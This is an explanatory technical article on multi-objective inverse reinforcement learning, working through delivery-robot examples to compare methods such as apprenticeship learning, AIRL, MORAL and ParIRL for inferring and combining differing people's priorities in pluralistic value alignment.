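# Learning a range of trade-off policies from demonstrations, and what it offers pluralistic value alignment

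## Rewards with several parts, and how demonstrations reveal them

Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer, from records of people's behaviour, which goals they pursue and how much each goal matters to them. It combines two older fields. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its multi-objective version keeps several rewards separate (one for speed and one for safety, say) instead of adding them up in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. The combination is useful when people are all competent at a task but do it differently because they give its goals different weights. It usually produces a range of behaviours to suit different priorities.

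### States, policies and returns

For a robot that delivers parcels, the *state* is whatever matters for its next decision, such as its position, its load and the people in the corridor. An *action* is a move available in a state, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Some policies are random and give each action a probability. The robot earns a reward after every action. In most reinforcement learning, this reward is a single number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the alternative, in which each action earns a *reward vector*, a list of numbers with one for each *objective*.

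A policy's *return* is the total reward it collects over time, again with one number per objective. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less: a reward that arrives k steps later counts for only γ^k times its face value. In symbols, the return of a policy π is

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{r}_{k+1}\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

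where **r** is the reward vector at each step and the 𝔼 averages over chance. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot earns 2 points for speed on each of three steps but brushes past a pedestrian on the second, which costs it a point of safety. Its return is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 for speed and −0.9 for safety.

Policies are easy to rank when each is scored by a single number, but with two numbers, one policy may be faster and another safer, and the scores alone don't determine which is better. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The returns of all the Pareto-optimal policies form the *Pareto front*. If more of each objective is always better, any policy whose returns are off the front can be ruled out, whatever anyone's priorities.

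Choosing among the remaining policies requires more information. The simplest kind is a set of *weights*, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. *Linear scalarisation* multiplies each part of the return by its weight and adds the results to give a single score, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. Applying the weights to the total gives the same score as applying them to each reward vector before totalling, so someone who knows the weights can convert the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward.

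Keeping the objectives separate is often useful only when the designer doesn't know the weights or the weights may change. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue that an engineer who fixes the weights in advance has to guess both what the decision makers want and what behaviour the weights will produce. The behaviour is hard to predict, since doubling the weight on power output need not double the power. They compare two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first trained a controller on one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better controllers. Single scores also explain very little about a decision. If a robot smashes a vase, its owner learns much more from hearing that a swerve would have raised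 the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5% than from hearing that the swerve scored 3.451 lower.

In other cases the weights are not known until shortly before a plan is needed. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution, where the operator has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Recomputing the plan every morning may be infeasible. The operator can instead compute, once, a set of plans that includes the best one for any price. This takes more computation at the start, but each day the operator only has to look up the plan for that day's price.

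### Three policies for the delivery robot

Suppose the robot has three policies worth considering. Policy A hurries, and its returns for speed and safety are (10, 2). Policy B is brisk but careful, with returns of (7, 7). Policy C creeps along, with returns of (1, 9). No policy dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. Then A scores 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, B always scores 7, and C scores w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w.

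| Weight on speed | A (10, 2) | B (7, 7) | C (1, 9) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 7 | 8.2 | C |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7 | 7 | B and C tie |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7 | 5.8 | B |
| 0.625 | 7 | 7 | 4 | A and B tie |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 7 | 2.6 | A |

C is best when 9 − 8w exceeds 7, which means the speed weight w is under 0.25. A is best when 2 + 8w exceeds 7, which means w is above 0.625. B is best in between. Three policies are therefore enough to serve all of the infinitely many possible weights.

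The robot example generalizes. Hayes and colleagues note that when a problem has finitely many states and actions, there is always a finite set of policies that contains a best one for every choice of linear weights. They call such a set a convex coverage set. The set may still be large, and how many policies one needs in practice is an empirical question.

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for an agent whose priorities change over time. Their method stores a finite number of policies. When new weights arrive, it picks a suitable stored policy and improves on it. They hoped that a small number of optimal policies would cover the infinitely many weightings well, and found that it did in two test domains: network routing, and a version of Buridan's ass, the animal that stands undecided between two helpings of food.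 If a new customer has a speed weight of 0.5, the delivery robot needs three short sums and no training.

Results from two domains are weak evidence about larger problems, where the number of stored policies can grow large. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, raise this problem with methods that learn many separate policies. Natarajan and Tadepalli's algorithm is also tabular, so it keeps a separate entry for every state. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is not feasible for problems that need a neural network instead of a table. Both groups used a single network that takes the weights as an input, so that changing the weights changes the behaviour. Yang and colleagues also let the network use what it discovered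 under one set of weights to improve its behaviour under another, and reported a twofold average improvement over an earlier single-network approach on the video game Super Mario Bros. A *policy set* can therefore be a collection of separate policies or a single adjustable one. Researchers are still studying changing priorities. Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, study an agent that cannot see the weights and has to keep estimating them as they drift.

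A set of policies built from linear weights can leave out some that are Pareto-optimal. Suppose the robot has a fourth policy, D, with returns (4, 7.5). D is Pareto-optimal, since it is safer than B and faster than C. But it sits in a dent in the Pareto front, and no linear weights select it, because under any weights that favour D over B, C beats D by more. Random mixing partly solves this. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between B and C averages (4, 8), which is as fast as D and safer. Hayes and colleagues observe that such mixtures make a convex coverage set sufficient even for people whose preferences are not linear, but they add that patients would probably object to a clinic that selected medicines at random.

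### From behaviour back to reward

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the reward vectors, an assumption that IRL drops. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterise every reward under which a given policy would be optimal and derive three algorithms. Two need the entire policy. The more realistic third works from a finite set of *trajectories*, the recorded sequences of what the demonstrator did. Typically many rewards fit the same policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) also stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell therefore choose one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

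The multi-objective work owes more to Abbeel and Ng (2004), *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the reward has several parts from the start. In their example of highway driving, a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights. They therefore assume that the *features* are known (such as whether the car has just collided with another, or which lane it is in) and that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some unknown weighted sum of them. These features correspond to objectives, and their discounted totals to returns.

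Their key observation is that two policies with nearly equal returns on every feature will score nearly the same under *any* weights. The learner doesn't need the demonstrator's weights, then. It needs a policy whose returns match. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats a short cycle:

1. Find weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible.
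2. Train the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
3. Stop once the margin falls below a chosen tolerance.

The delivery robot can illustrate this cycle in the simpler variant that Abbeel and Ng call the projection method. The demonstrator follows B, with returns (7, 7), and the learner starts with C, at (1, 9). The first weights are the demonstrator's returns minus the learner's, (6, −2), which favour more speed and less safety. The method allows negative weights along the way. The best policy for those weights is A. The next weights are perpendicular to the line through the returns of C and A, pointing towards (7, 7). Rescaled to sum to one, they are 0.4375 for speed and 0.5625 for safety. B is the best policy for these weights and matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops.

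The policy is right, but the weights are only one possibility. Seeing someone choose B shows only that their speed weight is between 0.25 and 0.625. Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance close to the demonstrator's, but say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward.

This uncertainty hardly matters for copying B, but it matters when circumstances change. Suppose building work makes B impossible. A person with a speed weight of 0.3 would now want C (6.6 against 4.4 for A), while a person with a speed weight of 0.6 would want A (6.8 against 4.2 for C), even though their demonstrations looked identical. The recovered weights don't settle the choice either, since A and C tie at 5.5 when the speed weight is 0.4375. Another observation would help. If the demonstrator picks A once B is unavailable, the interval shrinks to between 0.4375 and 0.625.

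Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrated trajectories sufficient for a learner to reach a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 regions as the features and rewards in only a few of them. Both variants of the method approached the demonstrator's returns at similar rates. But somebody has to list the features beforehand, and for much human behaviour nobody knows what they are.

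Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learns a reward without a hand-made list. It trains two components in alternation. One is a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a given step of behaviour came from the demonstrator and not from the learner's current policy. The other is the policy itself, which trains on the reward

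$$r=\log D-\log(1-D).$$

The reward is positive for steps that resemble the demonstrator's and negative for steps that don't. As the policy improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. The discriminator then retrains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

AIRL produces a usable reward because its discriminator has a fixed form, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π), where f is a learned function and π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), doesn't impose this form, and at its optimum its discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, which leaves a good policy but no usable reward. Fu and colleagues found AIRL about as good as GAIL at plain imitation and far better when they changed how the environment worked after training. AIRL remains in use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning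 for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) states that its rewards carry over to changed environments, but warns that it may require a lot of computation.

### Several people, one reward

These methods assume that the data come from a single expert policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) makes this assumption for every recorded step in its formal set-up. Yet two of its examples are workers' choices between job offers and physicians' treatment decisions, which are used to infer how physicians balance risk and benefit. Physicians probably don't all strike the same balance.

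Suppose two people demonstrate for the delivery robot. The first has a speed weight of 0.8 and follows A, and the second has a speed weight of 0.1 and follows C. An engineer pools equal numbers of their deliveries without recording who made each one. The average return in the pool is (5.5, 5.5).

No single set of positive weights explains this pool. A and C score equally only at a speed weight of 0.4375, where each gets 5.5 and B gets 7, so a single person with those weights would have chosen B every time. If the fitting procedure allows negative weights, the only linear reward that makes both A and C optimal, apart from zero for everything, is the same one with its signs reversed. That reward would imply that the demonstrators dislike both speed and safety.

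It also doesn't help to assume that people choose noisily, with better policies exponentially more likely than worse ones (AIRL rests on a model of this family). When we fit this model to the pool of choices among A, B and C, using non-negative weights, the best fit is a reward of zero, with everyone picking at random. Any other non-negative weights make the pool less likely, because they either raise the probability of B, which neither person chose, or favour one of A and C over the other, although the pool holds equal numbers of both.

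Abbeel and Ng's method does reproduce the pool, because it only matches returns. If it starts from C, it ends with a policy that tosses a coin between A and C before each delivery. Both people score this policy at 5.5, though they would give B a 7 and each would give more than 8 to the policy they demonstrated.

B may be a good compromise for these two people, but choosing it is a decision about how to treat people who disagree, and a single fitted reward contains no trace of the disagreement. *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) makes the general point that when an agent has several users, combining their rewards into one can lose vital information and lead to incorrect solutions. If we keep the two demonstrators separate, we can infer from the same data that one person's speed weight is above 0.625 and the other's is below 0.25.

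Such differences are the concern of *pluralistic alignment*, the effort to make AI systems serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, frame this as a multi-objective problem. They expect it to be very difficult for a designer to write one utility function for everyone, and the result may simply represent the average and neglect minority views. Alternatively, the system could learn a set of policies and leave the choice open until it has to act, when a user can supply their own weights or a group can consult or vote. This is a demanding approach because the objectives must include everything that any affected person considers relevant. Demonstrations seem a promising source of both objectives and weights, since people who cannot state their priorities can often show them. It is less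 clear whether a policy set learned this way will contain a policy each person would choose, or who should pick the policy when everyone has to share one robot.

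## Learning a reward from each demonstrator, then asking how to weigh them

Even when two demonstrators' recordings stay separate, somebody has to find out what each person cares about and how much. We can start with a simpler case, in which a designer has already written down the objectives and only one person's weights are missing.

### Reading one person's weights from their behaviour

*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) gives the example of a portfolio manager who knows that profit matters more than risk, but not whether profit's weight should be 0.7 or 0.8. They add that a small error in the weights can produce a very different policy. Earlier methods ran a search like Abbeel and Ng's for every new demonstrator, training an agent from scratch on each guess at the weights.

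Lu and colleagues do the expensive part once. Their method, *dynamic weight-based preference inference*, has three steps:

1. Train an agent that can act on any weights it receives.
2. Run this agent under many different weights and record the return it collects each time.
3. Train an ordinary neural network to work backwards from returns to weights, by minimising the squared error of its predictions.

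When a person then demonstrates the task, the network estimates their weights in under a second. It is trained entirely on simulated demonstrations, some of which include mistakes because real demonstrators make them. In the 2023 version, three-quarters of the training examples contained wasted steps. In a longer journal version with the same title, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) made half of the examples imperfect by letting the agent sometimes take its second- or third-best action.

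The simplest test was a grid with ten treasures, where every step costs time and each treasure is the best destination for some range of weights. These ranges are known, so an inference counts as correct if it falls inside the right one. The 2023 network was correct for all ten treasures, with or without wasted steps in the demonstrations, while two older methods managed eight or nine. Five of its results from efficient demonstrations were:

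| Treasure | Weights on treasure for which it is the best destination | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.34–0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.51–1.00 | 0.75 |

For the wide ranges, the inferred weight is close to the middle. Squared error should have this effect, because the best single guess among weights that lead to the same behaviour is their average. A network trained this way on the delivery robot, with evenly spread weights, would infer a speed weight of 0.4375 from any demonstration of policy B, whether the person's true weight was 0.3 or 0.6. The perfect score therefore means only that the inferred weights reproduce the behaviour. Lu and colleagues accept this, and in 2024 they defined an inference as correct if it leads to an equivalent policy. Such an inference is enough to copy someone, but not to predict their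 choice when circumstances change.

The errors are more visible in larger problems. In Traffic, an agent collects two items near a busy road and has five objectives. For a demonstrator who always played safe, the 2023 network recovered the two large weights exactly (0.45 for collecting items and 0.44 for avoiding collisions) and missed the three small ones by up to 0.05. In Item Gathering, the agent shares a grid with another agent that seeks only red items. A "cooperative" demonstrator put a weight of 0.30 on red items and 0.15 on green ones, but the network inferred 0.07 and 0.28. It inferred almost the same weights for the "fair" and "generous" demonstrators, so it failed to distinguish three different sets of priorities. Perhaps the demonstrators' returns overlapped too much to separate them, since the items appear in random places every time.

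The 2024 version instead measures error by comparing the returns that the inferred and true weights produce. By this measure, its error was 95% and 98% lower than those of the two older methods in Traffic, and about 75% lower than both in Item Gathering. But in all these tests the demonstrator was the same kind of trained agent that had produced the training data, and both versions leave human demonstrations to future work. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) also applies the method to home energy use, where customers trade cost against comfort.

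Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, brought people into the evaluation. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object, and its objectives include saving time, exploring and staying safe. Someone in a hurry might want weights of (1, 0, 0), while someone with a sleeping child might want (0, 0.3, 0.7). Hwang and colleagues first train a single policy π that takes the weights as input, and then freeze it. To infer a person's weights from a demonstration, they look for the weights **w** under which the frozen policy would have been most likely to take the same actions:

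$$\max_{\mathbf{w}}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t;\mathbf{w})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the person's action at step t. Fitting at most five weights is much faster than learning a reward from scratch. The method also uses each separate action, whereas Lu and colleagues use only the totals by default.

People could also choose between recorded runs of the robot, or give an instruction in words for ChatGPT to convert into weights. Choosing between runs worked best of the three. Comparing groups of runs, each produced with one set of weights, improved on this by 17.8% in the human evaluation. So demonstrations may not be the best source of weights, even when people can provide them.

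### One reward per demonstrator

Every method so far needs a designer to list the objectives. *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already removed part of this requirement. Its system learns objectives from demonstrations, then learns how to weigh them by asking questions.

MORAL starts with demonstrations labeled by demonstrator. It runs AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, separately on each person's demonstrations to learn a reward function and a policy that imitates that person. The reward functions form a vector in which each component scores actions by one demonstrator's standards. A designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task as another component. MORAL also divides each learned reward by the size of the return its imitation policy earns, so that rewards with large values don't dominate the others.

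The weights come next. MORAL starts with a probability distribution that treats all non-negative weights up to a fixed overall size as equally likely. It then repeats a loop:

1. Take the average weights under the current distribution and train the policy for a while on the single reward that they produce.
2. Pick two runs from this training and ask a person which is better.
3. Raise the probability of weights that fit the answer and lower the probability of the rest.

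The third step needs a model of how people answer. MORAL uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability of preferring run i to run j is

$$p(i\succ j\mid\mathbf{w})=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i)}{\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i)+\exp(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j)}$$

where **r**ᵢ and **r**ⱼ are the total rewards of the two runs. Suppose there are two demonstrators, and the weight on the first one's reward is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability (the second gets the remainder). The first run scores 1 on the first demonstrator's reward and 0 on the second's, and the other run scores 0 and 1. Under the three possible weights, the chance that somebody prefers the first run is 0.35, 0.50 or 0.65. If they do prefer it, the probabilities of the three weights change from a third each to 0.24, 0.33 and 0.43. The average weight rises from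 0.5 to 0.56, and the policy trains on that next.

A question teaches MORAL nothing about the weights if the model predicts the same answer whatever they are, as it does when one run scores 1 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. MORAL therefore looks for pairs where either answer would rule out a lot. For each candidate pair, it calculates how much probability each answer would be expected to remove and takes the smaller amount. It then asks about the pair for which this amount is largest. The first pair above scores 0.5 and the second 0.27.

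Peschl and colleagues also prove what kind of compromise the policy makes. Suppose demonstrator i produces trajectories at random, with better ones exponentially more likely under the reward $r_i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the policy's trajectories and this demonstrator's is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\log Z_i$$

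where $Z_i$ is a constant that makes the demonstrator's probabilities sum to one. Multiply each divergence by that demonstrator's weight and add them up. If the weights sum to one, the result is the weighted reward with its sign reversed, plus a term that penalises predictable behaviour and some constants. So a policy that maximises the weighted reward, with a bonus for randomness, also minimises the weighted distance to all the demonstrators.

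This can solve the problem of the pooled recordings. Suppose that AIRL recovers the real priorities of the delivery robot's two demonstrators, whose speed weights were 0.8 and 0.1. If we weight the two people equally, B has the highest average score, at 7, against 5.6 for A and 5.4 for C. The robot would then choose B, a compromise that neither person demonstrated, whereas the robot trained on the pooled recordings chose A or C with equal probability.

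### The emergency and delivery experiments

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL on two small grids, with programs in place of people for both the demonstrations and the answers.

The Emergency grid has 36 squares, six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner, and the agent has 75 steps. A hand-written reward gives the agent points for every step it spends at the extinguisher and none for rescuing people. MORAL learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to rescue as many people as possible. It then used 25 queries, each comparing two runs. A program answered them by choosing the run that saved more people or, in a tie, the run with more time at the extinguisher.

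The baseline was deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method that trains a single reward network on comparisons alone.

| Method | People saved (of 6) | Time at the extinguisher | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| Learning from comparisons alone | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

MORAL needed one-fortieth as many comparisons as the baseline, and its policy spent over three times as long on the fire. After ten questions, the policy already saved everyone consistently, though it spent less time at the extinguisher. But MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written fire reward, and Peschl and colleagues gave the baseline extra comparisons to make up for this. The result is good evidence that demonstrations and a known task reward can replace many questions, but weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves. Since there was only one demonstrator,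 it also doesn't test whether MORAL can handle disagreement between demonstrators.

In the Delivery experiment, an agent on a 16-by-16 grid has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, with 12 opportunities for each. The grid also has eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues wrote the delivery reward by hand, then trained MORAL on many target ratios for the three tasks, such as 3:1:1, with 25 questions for each ratio. A program answered each question by choosing whichever of two runs had a mix of tasks closer to the target.

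The trained policies covered a wide range of trade-offs, and most matched their target ratios almost perfectly. But matching a ratio doesn't show how much work an agent does. An agent that delivers one package, helps one person and cleans one tile matches a 1:1:1 target as well as one that does four of each. Few of the policies dominated one another, which is some evidence that they weren't doing too little, because a policy that did little would usually do worse on every task than one that did more. The baseline received 5,000 comparisons for each of three ratios. It roughly matched the targets but didn't reach Pareto-optimal policies, and on two of the ratios it failed to learn to avoid vases.

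Neither the hand-written reward nor the answers to MORAL's questions took the vases into account, so any care the agent took around them came from the demonstrations. It took less care when delivery had a higher weight. Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the agent by removing the delivery reward and answering all 25 questions in favour of the run that broke *more* vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because no mixture of two rewards that both penalise breakage can encourage it.

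This protection limits pluralism. If the answers can only mix what the demonstrators showed, they can't express priorities outside the demonstrators' range. With demonstrators at speed weights of 0.8 and 0.1, a user with a speed weight of 0.95 can get no closer than 0.8. That is harmless for the delivery robot, since A is best at both 0.8 and 0.95, but it might not be in a problem with more policies. The protection also disappears if even one demonstrator is careless with vases, as Peschl and colleagues acknowledge.

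With MORAL's selected questions, the policies came closer to their targets as the number of questions grew, but with randomly chosen questions, 50 did worse than 25. When one answer in ten was random, the error rose sharply. Even so, selected questions with three random answers in ten did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. The test doesn't cover the non-random ways in which real people are also inconsistent.

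### One tuned policy at a time

Each Delivery policy came from its own run of questions and training. The rewards learned from the demonstrators can be reused, but a user with different priorities needs 25 more answers and another 8 million steps of simulated practice. Peschl and colleagues present this as more efficient than computing a whole set of policies to find one. That is reasonable for a single household robot, but not when thousands of people each want their own policy.

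A policy that takes the weights as input, like the one in *Promptable Behaviors*, would avoid the retraining. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines such a policy with a reward vector learned from comparisons. But in its formal set-up, each comparison comes with the weights the judge is using, whereas MORAL tries to infer those weights from the answers to its questions.

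### Does one demonstrator stand for one norm?

In Delivery, Peschl and colleagues trained one demonstrator to help and the other to clean, so the weight on a demonstrator was also the weight on a norm. Most people don't represent a single norm. The delivery robot's demonstrators both care about speed and safety, in different proportions, so each learned reward already contains a trade-off between the two. A weight on such a reward measures how much a person counts rather than how much speed or safety counts.

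The choice of demonstrators then matters. With one person of each kind and equal weights, the combined speed weight is 0.45 and the robot follows B. If we recruit eight more people who share the first person's priorities, equal weights on the ten rewards give a combined speed weight of 0.73. The robot now starts with A, although nobody's priorities have changed. The answers can correct this later, but 25 answers then have to determine ten weights instead of two. MORAL's scaling of the rewards isn't neutral either, because it makes each person's imitation policy worth about the same before anyone has answered a question.

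Peschl and colleagues concede that learning a separate reward for every demonstrator may be infeasible with large real-world datasets, and suggest learning one for each common pattern of behaviour instead. They also report that training a new policy on an AIRL reward gave worse performance, which suggests that the reward is partly tied to the situations its original imitation policy encountered. A reward learned from someone who always follows A may therefore rate a compromise like B badly only because B is missing from that person's recordings.

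Another difficulty is that MORAL relies on a single person, who need not be one of the demonstrators, to answer the questions that decide which policy to aim for. Suppose instead that two people with opposite priorities answer the question in the earlier example and disagree. The probabilities of the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.32, 0.35 and 0.32, so the middle weight becomes slightly more likely and the average weight stays at 0.5. This result looks the same as if one person who hardly cares had answered, even though the two people disagree strongly. The pooling problem has returned at the question stage, because keeping the demonstrators separate preserves their disagreement only until somebody has to choose the weights.

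### Weights that change with circumstances

The methods so far also assume that a person's weights stay fixed. Hwang and colleagues state this assumption, and MORAL updates its distribution as if every answer, old or new, were evidence about the same weights. Someone who wants speed on a busy Monday and quiet on a Sunday would therefore appear to contradict themselves.

Dynamic Preference Inference, a 2026 system by Cao and colleagues for weights that change over time, drops this assumption. A network takes the last few states and outputs a probability distribution over the current weights. The agent samples eight sets of weights from this distribution and acts on the set with the highest predicted score. Cao and colleagues give the example of a person queuing for food who waits patiently at first but cuts in line as hunger grows and time runs out.

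They tested the system in a simulated queue and a maze, where sudden events such as a shorter deadline or new hazards changed what the agent needed to do. In the queue it succeeded in 40% of episodes, compared with 25% for the best baseline in the main comparison. In the maze it succeeded in 59%, while no baseline in that comparison got above about 1%. But those baselines were weak. An agent trained only to succeed, using a single ordinary reward, succeeded in 47% of queue episodes and 61% of maze episodes, although its average return was far lower. An agent that received the event signals directly, along with hand-written rules for changing the weights, reached 49% in the queue and 63% in the maze.

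These weights are inferred from the agent's own returns, so they don't represent any person's priorities. The method treats weights as more plausible when they give those returns a higher score. This rule favours more weight on speed when the delivery robot is following the hurried policy A, and more on safety when it is following the slow policy C. Cao and colleagues recognise that the weights could become unstable or opportunistic, so they add terms to stabilise them. One of these terms is designed to discourage the agent from putting weight on objectives it cannot currently achieve.

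That may suit an agent that has to finish a task under changing conditions, but it would poorly represent someone who wants fairness most when fairness is hardest to achieve. To follow that person's changing priorities, a system would need evidence from them, such as recent demonstrations or answers, and would need to give older evidence less weight.

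## Building the full range of policies from two contrasting demonstrators

MORAL requires more questions and retraining for every new set of priorities. Preparing a whole set of policies in advance would be more convenient, but nobody is likely to have recordings of people with every possible set of priorities. In *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) start from just two sets of recordings, made by demonstrators who favour different objectives, and try to fill in the policies between them. Their system, ParIRL, is not given the true rewards or the demonstrators' weights.

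ParIRL looks for rewards between those of the two demonstrators and trains a policy on each. A mixture of two rewards can lead to a compromise that appears in neither demonstrator's recordings, as with the delivery robot's policy B. It would be simpler to blend the recordings, perhaps with 70% from one demonstrator and 30% from the other, and imitate the blend, but that brings back the pooling problem. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) gives the example of two drivers whose joint imitator goes fast in some states and cautiously in others.

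### Working inwards

ParIRL has four steps:

1. Run AIRL separately on each demonstrator's recordings, which gives two rewards and two policies.
2. Copy each reward and its policy, then retrain the copies so that the new reward ends up a small, fixed distance from the one it came from and a larger, fixed distance from the other.
3. Record how the two new policies behave, and repeat step 2 with the two newest rewards in place of the old ones.
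4. Train a single network on the recorded behaviour of all the policies, with weights as an extra input.

The fixed distances enter through a penalty. Let $\tilde r$ be the new reward, $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ the two rewards from the previous round, d a measure of the distance between rewards, and ε₁ and ε₂ the target distances. The penalty is

$$I(\tilde r)=\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(\epsilon_j-d(\tilde r,\tilde r_j)\big)^2$$

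AIRL's discriminator normally learns only to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's. In ParIRL, it learns to distinguish the previous round's recordings on both sides from the learner's steps, and its objective also subtracts β times the penalty. Kim and colleagues set β to 9.

They choose the targets so that ε₁ and ε₂ add up to the distance between the two old rewards. A new reward can then come close to meeting both targets only if it is roughly a mixture of the two old ones. Similarly, if two towns are 40 km apart, a third town that is 5 km from one and 35 km from the other must be on the straight line between them.

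Suppose the delivery robot now has a fast demonstrator, with a speed weight of 0.8, and a careful one, with a speed weight of 0.3. To keep the calculation simple, assume that AIRL recovers both rewards exactly, that the speed and safety rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, and that the smaller target is always 0.05 on the distance scale described below. The rewards that come closest to meeting the targets then have these speed weights:

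| Round | Starting from the fast side | Starting from the careful side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The ten rewards all lie between the two demonstrators' rewards and are spaced quite evenly. Policy A is best above a speed weight of 0.625 and B is best from 0.25 to 0.625, so the robot learns A and B but not C. Someone with a speed weight of 0.1 has to settle for B, which they score at 7, although they would score C at 8.2.

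Kim and colleagues ran six rounds on their simpler tasks and eleven on the harder ones, producing 12 and 22 policies respectively. Because each round starts from copies of neighbouring policies, ParIRL needed 13–25% as many training steps as the IRL methods they compared it with.

The network in the last step is a *diffusion model*, which produces an output, here the robot's next action, by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Kim and colleagues call this step *distillation*. It lets a user enter any weights, including weights between those of two neighbouring policies, without more training.

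### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor way to measure the distance between them, because very different rewards can have the same best policy. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best policy the same. So does *potential shaping*. It gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as its closeness to the delivery address, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. The robot now earns extra reward for getting closer and loses some for moving away. Over a whole trajectory these extras add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so they can't favour one policy over another.

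Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores both changes. They call it *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. The formula takes the reward for a move, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the state where the move ends, subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where it starts, and subtracts a constant. Whatever shaping adds to the first term also appears in the averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels.

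EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over some collection of moves, and converts it to a distance:

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

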